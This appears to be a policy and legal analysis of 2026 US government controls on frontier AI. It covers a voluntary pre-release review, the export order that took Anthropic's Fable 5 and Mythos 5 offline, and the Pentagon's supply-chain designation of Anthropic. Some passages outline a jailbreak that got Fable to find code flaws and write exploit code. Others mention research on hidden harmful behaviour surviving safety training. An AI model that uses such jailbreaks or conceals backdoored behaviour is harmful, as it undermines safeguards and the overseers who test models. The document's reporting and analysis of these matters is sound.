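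According to a *Politico* report cited by Campus Technology, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent the White House joint comments on a draft and won its agreement that they could continue A/B testing during development without interference. In A/B testing, a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Depending on how the framework defines A/B testing, some users might get a powerful model before the government has reviewed it.

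The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose testing institute also relies on developers for access to models.

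It is unclear whether any model has gone through the finished framework. The government's best-documented dealings over particular models all came before the framework was finished, and Forlini lists three. After the export controls of June, officials worked with Anthropic on stronger security before its models returned. They also worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. A later voluntary accord between the White House and six companies deals mainly with the companies' own controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of the year.

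### Can a voluntary review work as a veto?

The GPT-5.6 release is the best evidence that an informal government request can delay a major product. OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would start with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, and that it had told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had told OpenAI it could go ahead. The broad release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement and more than three weeks before the framework was due.

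The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI complied because the Commerce Department had taken Anthropic's models off the market two weeks earlier. The timing fits, but nobody has published evidence of OpenAI's reasoning. Although the think tank regularly criticizes Trump, the Foundation for American Innovation reached the same conclusion from the other side of politics. Its 26 June blog post, *What Should Be Done* (2026), argued that the order had become an involuntary preapproval system.

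The government can put pressure on companies through money as well as sanctions. It buys AI, funds research, and decides who works on classified systems and critical infrastructure programmes. It could expect companies that want any of this work or funding to take part in the review, though the administration has not confirmed any such condition. The stakes are growing because a presidential memorandum of 5 June told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Lawyers writing for Mondaq add that refusing could harm a company's reputation, and conclude that participation may be close to mandatory in practice.

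However, a company may refuse without breaking any law or owing a fine. The threat of losing federal contracts is weak against a developer that sells nothing to the government, and the government has even less leverage over foreign developers. Officials could still use export controls, but they would then have to rely on the law behind those controls and might have to defend the decision in court. Thirteen days is also only a delay, and in the documented cases the models did eventually reach users. An administration that wants the best technology "deployed rapidly", in the order's words, has reasons not to hold models for long.

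Compliance is also ambiguous evidence that companies cannot refuse the review, because the leading ones may want it. Just Security argues that they can gain legitimacy from the government's involvement, influence who counts as a trusted partner, and make it harder for smaller companies to compete. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI released a nine-page policy paper on governing frontier AI, and one of its executives told *Politico* that the company would press for mandatory evaluations.

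The review seems to give the government a power to delay releases, at least by the large American companies that sell proprietary models. That power comes from the threat of other measures, not from the order itself, and the evidence for it is one clear case. Whether the government could block a release permanently is untested. A company facing a permanent ban would have far more reason to go to court than one facing a two-week delay.

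A veto improves safety only if the officials using it judge models well. The Foundation for American Innovation's post complains that nobody, seemingly including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval. Without a standard, engineers don't know what to build to, and officials can be lenient with friends and harsh with enemies without outsiders being able to prove it. The Center for American Progress imagines a White House that counts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leaves out its Democratic equivalent, or that holds back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. These cases are hypothetical, but nothing in the published rules would expose them if they happened.

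Opponents of mandatory review fear the same abuse from a formal system. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in May that any regulatory choke point would become a political tool for later administrations. It preferred that companies simply share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release, which needs no new law. Later events weaken this argument, because officials acquired a choke point without a new law, with fewer safeguards than Congress would probably have written. The Center for American Progress would rather Congress explicitly authorize temporary restrictions on a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

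The order may have made such a law easier to write. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that a mandatory system would need a government benchmark for determining when a model has become dangerous, and that agencies are now building one. The law firm Skadden also sees the order as a possible foundation for more substantial oversight. Its *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans.

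In November 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make the review compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, and information about their training and safety tests, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The tests would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the NSA missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

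## The export-control order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The June review is voluntary, but the government also has older powers that do not require a company's consent. It used one of them on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

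### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has filters that block most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. Anthropic says the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped probe Fable's safeguards before the launch (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

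Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around the safeguards, and the administration learned of it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of Friday 12 June. An official said the administration spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and would not explain the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm. By about 10 pm, users had lost access to Fable.

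The ban on foreigners may have been meant to take the product offline for everyone. According to a reporter's post, *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei told Lutnick that day, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If that is accurate, Lutnick knew the order would cut off Americans too and intended it to.

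On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. A second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5, the version with weaker safeguards, without a licence to organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use it again. Everybody else still needed a licence, and Fable 5 stayed offline, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

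### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The day after the order, David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, gave the administration's account on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak for Fable, a way of prompting the model that gets round its safeguards. According to Sacks, officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and they issued the order reluctantly after he refused. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying the jailbreak made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon".

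Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and found that its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

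These tests covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, so they do not rule out that the technique would achieve more on other flaws. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi proposed an experiment that could settle this. Testers would take real, unpatched code with a flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models cannot. They would attack it using the jailbroken Fable, without knowing where to look, and compare the results with those from weaker models. A clear advantage for Fable would support Sacks.

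Lutnick's letter also cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would get the models. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cited anonymous sources for a more specific worry, that a China-linked organisation had already gained access to Mythos. Semafor could not establish which organisation or how. In July, members of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, about reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, according to S&P Global (2026). He said it came from the government's own evaluation of the risk, and when asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

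That answer is awkward for the government, because Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, published after the dispute had ended, and it does not show what CAISI thought on 12 June.

Some observers saw the order as punishment. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new restrictions. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. But two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI to hold back its own new model, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. Anthropic had also helped make the government's case. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company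 had held back an earlier Mythos model because of its hacking skills, and that the security researcher Peter Girnus said a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

### What Anthropic agreed to

In his 30 June letter, seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in its models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

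Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests, and says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and Fable passes those to the weaker Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's published commitments go well beyond the fix. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic will give the government expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and its engineers will work alongside the testers. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and show them its threat reports before publication. It will also set aside computing power and staff for joint research, and work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry. Trump's June order had asked companies only for access to covered models and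 for help in choosing early users.

Anthropic calls these commitments a collaboration, but Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, according to LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026). He said in a post on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported. Licensing agencies give this kind of approval, yet four weeks earlier Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of new models.

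Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a system for scoring the severity of jailbreaks. The criteria would be how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. No agreed scale existed on 12 June, when the two sides were arguing about severity.

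### How export law reached a chatbot

The Commerce Department gets its export-control authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers commercial goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which Kessler runs, applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations and normally publishes which items, destinations, users or uses need a licence.

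When it wants to move faster, the bureau can send a company an is-informed letter, privately notifying it that it now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without the usual public comment period. Commerce has fairly regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Kessler told Congress that the bureau can send the letters without formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

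Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa receives controlled source code at a desk in San Francisco, her employer has exported it to Canada. American citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign. Because of this rule, the order could cover Anthropic's own foreign employees.

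Lutnick cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows the bureau to require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users, or be used for military-intelligence purposes, in countries of concern such as China and Russia.

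Formally, the letter let Anthropic keep serving Americans and required licences for everyone else. But Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and Commerce had threatened it with criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

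The legal dispute is about what Anthropic was allegedly exporting. Anyone who has the model's weights has the technology, and Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export law. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on weights would apply only to foreign employees with direct access to them. Those employees might include the people best placed to fix the jailbreak.

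The government could argue instead that the model's answers are the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and working instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Rozenshtein finds this arguable, but thinks it would justify banning all foreign use only if Fable's filters did not work, which the two sides disagreed about. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter named the models but did not identify any dangerous answers or controlled items.

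The order targeted use of the models, and Commerce's earlier positions weigh against treating that use as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website when the order came out, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The bureau also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not by itself count as releasing it.

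Commerce's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If a competitor can copy much of a model's ability by using it enough, use begins to look like a transfer of technology. The Harvard essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct something like the original source code from the code a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat sharing that runnable code with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The analogy is good, but it covers only foreigners inside the country.

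Congress seems to have thought that Commerce lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate foreign remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that lawmakers saw a need for new authority. The bill is only modest evidence that Commerce lacked the power, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

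The cited grounds also fit the order badly. A rule about military intelligence in particular countries does not obviously justify restricting a Canadian programmer or Britain's AI Security Institute, which lost access along with everyone else. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for concern about their use by foreign military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for imposing a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

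Another problem is that section 4817 sets out an interagency and public notice process for identifying emerging technologies. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed it. Kessler later said that no interagency review had taken place and that is-informed letters did not require one, which leaves open whether section 4817 requires one.

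The Commerce Department therefore had a plausible argument about model weights but a weak one about ordinary use, which made up most of what the order stopped. A court might still have deferred to the government on national security.

### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking the judge to strike down the directive. Legion is an American company that makes software for litigators and employs developers in Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because rivals could get ahead while it was without the newest model, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers, that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, and that Fable's answers were "informational materials",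 which American sanctions law protects from government control.

*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped the case after Lutnick lifted the order. The dismissal left the legal questions undecided. Legion's lawyer Diana Shutzer said that, without clear rules, every company building on American AI still faced the same threat of arbitrary disruption. The government can avoid an unfavourable ruling each time by withdrawing the order before a judge reaches the merits.

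Anthropic was better placed to sue but chose to comply and negotiate. Fortune (2026) suggested that it did so because it was preparing to go public and open hostility with the administration could have hindered the offering.

### Who may use the next model

OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on the same day Lutnick restored access to Mythos for an approved list. OpenAI called the limited preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

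By July the government seemed to be controlling access to models more widely. On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, now needed government approval under an arrangement called Gold Eagle. The White House said participation was voluntary.

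CNBC's sources were anonymous, but other evidence supports their account. The annex to the 26 June letter was an official list of permitted Mythos users. On 30 June, after the licence requirement had ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to readmit the rest of its Glasswing partners. It is less clear whether officials choose the names or mostly accept the companies' proposals. Cheng and Katzke listed government approval of particular contracts among their intermediate controls on customers. This arrangement comes close to that without any new law.

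Kessler was open about the reason for it. When a member of Congress asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in Trump's June order.

### The order as a veto

The order took the models offline quickly. Anthropic's users lost access about nine hours after the 1 pm call, if the company's source is right about the timing. The think tank CEPA says the shutdown came within 24 hours of a corporate complaint. But such an order could not have recalled an open model. Lutnick had no way to switch off Kimi K2.7, which could find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's evidence.

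The government did a poor job of presenting its evidence. Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The four House members had to ask for basic information, including what tests the department had run and whether other models had the same ability. Even if the method of attack had to stay secret, officials could have shown Anthropic the full case in private before acting.

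Anthropic had little chance to appeal. It could have applied for a licence, but the House members were still asking what criteria Commerce would use to grant one and who could restore access. In practice Anthropic had to satisfy the same officials who had issued the order. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a control with technical thresholds, using a category that the regulations reserve for newly controlled items. The rule would then apply to all developers, and they would know in advance which abilities would trigger it.

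The order mostly harmed people whom nobody suspected of wrongdoing. Anthropic said it was recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. They could still use its older models, so for most of them the harm was having to use a worse model. Cyber defenders lost more, and more than 120 security and technology professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Whether the order's benefit justified this harm depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was, and the government has published nothing that would let outsiders judge.

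Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official who called the order "cartoonish", speculated that people worried about extinction from AI might welcome it for slowing the industry down. It probably had little such effect, because it covered two finished models and Anthropic remained free to train their successors.

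## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the Defense Production Act

The government is also a customer of the AI companies, and it can use its contracts to demand things that no regulation requires. In early 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its models. Anthropic refused, and within a week Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had formally declared it a supply-chain risk. He invoked two laws, and has since lost in one federal court and won in another.

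### Two forbidden uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, under looser terms than Anthropic gave the public. They could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare", roughly weapons that choose and attack people without a human decision. The Pentagon does not seem to have seen these bans as a security problem at first. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

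That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

The Pentagon argued that the law and elected leaders decide how the military fights, and that a supplier that forbids lawful uses is claiming a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a ban, an arrangement no commander would want to depend on. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon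 that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions without human control, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A promise to obey the law therefore did not satisfy him, since a use may be lawful only because Congress has never considered it. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

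Anthropic had little practical power to enforce the bans. It could not see what Pentagon staff asked Claude to do, and it could not change or switch off a model once the model was running on Pentagon systems. The "veto" was a contractual promise that the Pentagon could have broken without Anthropic finding out.

### The ultimatum and OpenAI's agreement

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries understandable, but he gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

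The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Agencies with no military role, including the government's personnel office, obeyed quickly. Negotiations continued, and on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

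OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes but said the contract still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. To enforce this, OpenAI said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safety software in place and involve staff with security clearances. After criticism, the parties added explicit wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. In a leaked internal memo written the day Anthropic lost its own deal, Amodei dismissed his rival's safeguards as "safety theater".

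OpenAI published only extracts of the contract, so it is hard to tell whether its limits bind the Pentagon beyond existing law. If they do, the Pentagon gave OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic; otherwise, OpenAI gave up the point Anthropic had refused to concede.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so no court has decided whether it can force a developer to hand over a model on the government's terms. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It originally let the President requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. Three titles remain. Title I covers priority contracts and the allocation of supplies. Title III lets the government offer loans, grants and purchases to expand production, which may persuade a company to cooperate but can't compel it to. Title VII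 contains general powers, including information gathering.

The Defense Production Act lets the President require a company to accept an order that serves national defence and to fill it before other customers' orders. The Pentagon routinely uses these priority contracts for military supplies. Willful refusal is a crime, punishable by at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Of the Act's powers, this one could most easily compel a sale. Anthropic was already supplying Claude to the Pentagon, so it could hardly claim to be unable to supply it.

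Using the Act to change Anthropic's terms would be harder. Under Commerce Department regulations, a supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could plausibly have argued that its two bans were such terms, because they had applied to all Pentagon use from the start. The government could have replied, also plausibly, that Anthropic negotiated its usage rules customer by customer, or that the regulation protects only ordinary commercial terms such as price and payment.

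Forcing Anthropic to retrain a model would be harder still. The regulations also let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not supply, and a version of Claude trained to do what Anthropic's models refuse to do would arguably be a new product. Officials could answer that Anthropic already adapted models for national security customers, so this was a service it supplied. Anthropic would probably have claimed that the First Amendment protects its choices about what a model will write. The Act also excludes employment contracts from priority orders, so the government could order the company to do the work but could not stop its engineers from resigning. If unwilling staff did retrain the model, the military would have reason not to trust it in a war.

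Title I also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities. In April 2020, the government used this power to keep scarce masks and gloves from leaving the country. The President must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence before controlling its general distribution in the civilian market. Computing power is scarce, but a trained model is not, because copying it costs almost nothing. Officials could therefore use allocation to reserve data-centre capacity for the military or to send chips to a favoured developer. They might also try to attach new usage terms as conditions of an allocation, but that would require a very broad reading of the power. It does not obviously let them order a company to redesign a product.

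Under Title VII of the Defense Production Act, the government can demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony. It cannot use this power to make a company change its terms, or sell or retrain a model. But this is the power a president has used on frontier AI developers.

Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them, though a few provisions are permanent, including the basis for federal reviews of foreign investment. A renewal passed in 2018 ran to 30 September 2025, so Hegseth's threat in February 2026 relied on a later extension. Any new order would also need an extension in force when the President issued it.

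### The 2023 reports on large training runs

President Biden used the information power in an October 2023 executive order. It covered companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. These companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and what testers found when they tried to make the model do dangerous things. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

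In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Critics objected that Congress meant the Act to support defence production, and that Biden was stretching it to regulate a commercial technology. No court ruled on that objection. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce finalised the rule.

The reports gave the government no say over what a company built or sold, but they let officials learn about training before a model's release. The voluntary review of June 2026 offers this only if the developer chooses to take part. The reporting order was also a legally safer use of the Act than Hegseth's threat, because a power to demand information clearly covers questions about training but probably does not cover a demand to change a contract.

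### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Hegseth designated Anthropic separately under two laws, according to the company's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). Both let the government exclude a supplier whose products might expose government computer systems to attack or interference. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers, in September 2025. The laws are similar, but a difference in their wording decided the litigation.

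| | 2010 defence law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Possible reach | Defense Department contracts for sensitive systems | Potentially all federal contracts |
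| Court that heard Anthropic | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that Anthropic had to bring two cases because the 2018 Act requires challenges to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the notice.

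### The California ruling

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the designation under the 2010 law. In August she ruled against the government on almost every claim. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier, but found that the 2010 law concerns covert sabotage and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

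The Pentagon had also skipped steps that Congress and its own rules required. It did not tell Congress which milder measures it had considered. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. His four-page memo was ready one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it couldn't, the government argued instead that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. The government's worry still has some basis. Anthropic researchers found in 2024 that standard safety training could fail to remove a harmful behaviour they had deliberately hidden in a model, so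 tests might also miss one. But the same worry applies to every developer's models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's were no riskier than others.

Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public, and that they had denied it a chance to respond before acting. She also thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act undermined their case, because they had treated Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a danger. The two positions only partly conflict. A military can depend on a supplier it distrusts, but it would not normally force that supplier to keep building its software.

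### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in early June (Miller, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, 2026). In September two of the three judges upheld it. They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but they held that the 2018 Act depends on what a supplier does, not its motive (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

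The majority focused on how Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and held that this counts as manipulating the product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that, under this reading, a software company that can send out updates or cut off a customer for not paying might also qualify as a supply-chain risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive, as the words around it do. She warned that the government could otherwise designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

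The majority's reading is especially broad for AI developers because all the leading companies train their models to refuse some requests. If such training counts as manipulation, the law covers all of them, and officials decide which one to exclude.

The judges also disagreed with Lin about motive. Lin saw the friendly negotiations after the designation as a sign that the security rationale was a pretext. The D.C. majority noted that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through the company's years of public advocacy on AI safety, and concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute. Hegseth's announcement attacked both Anthropic's contract terms and its "rhetoric", so each court had evidence for its view. The majority also accepted that the Pentagon could act first and hear Anthropic's objections later, and that it could make a "clean break" without reviewing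 Claude system by system.

The rulings allow the Pentagon to remove Claude from its own systems and to stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. They block Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider boycott, which the government admitted had no legal basis.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers nearly every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it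 had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

### What a designation costs

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the measures. One partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration.

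The D.C. Circuit was less concerned. In April it called the financial risk "relatively contained", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and in September it noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion. Lin thought that growth after March proved little, since her order had by then blocked the harshest measures. But the designation under the 2018 Act, which her order did not cover, stayed in force, and Anthropic grew anyway. So a company with many other customers can survive exclusion from Pentagon work. Hegseth's boycott would have been much more dangerous, because it would have forced large companies, such as cloud providers, to choose between Anthropic and the military.

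Even a narrow ban may lead contractors to stop using Claude in more cases than the law requires. They are barred from using it in performing a covered contract, but the rule is unclear on whether that includes, for example, an accounting tool built on Claude. National Law Review expects some contractors to drop Anthropic's products altogether to be safe.

The dispute also hurt the government, which spent months in court and began removing a model that Hegseth himself had praised. In April, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, NASA and the Pentagon's own National Security Agency began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

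### What a company can refuse

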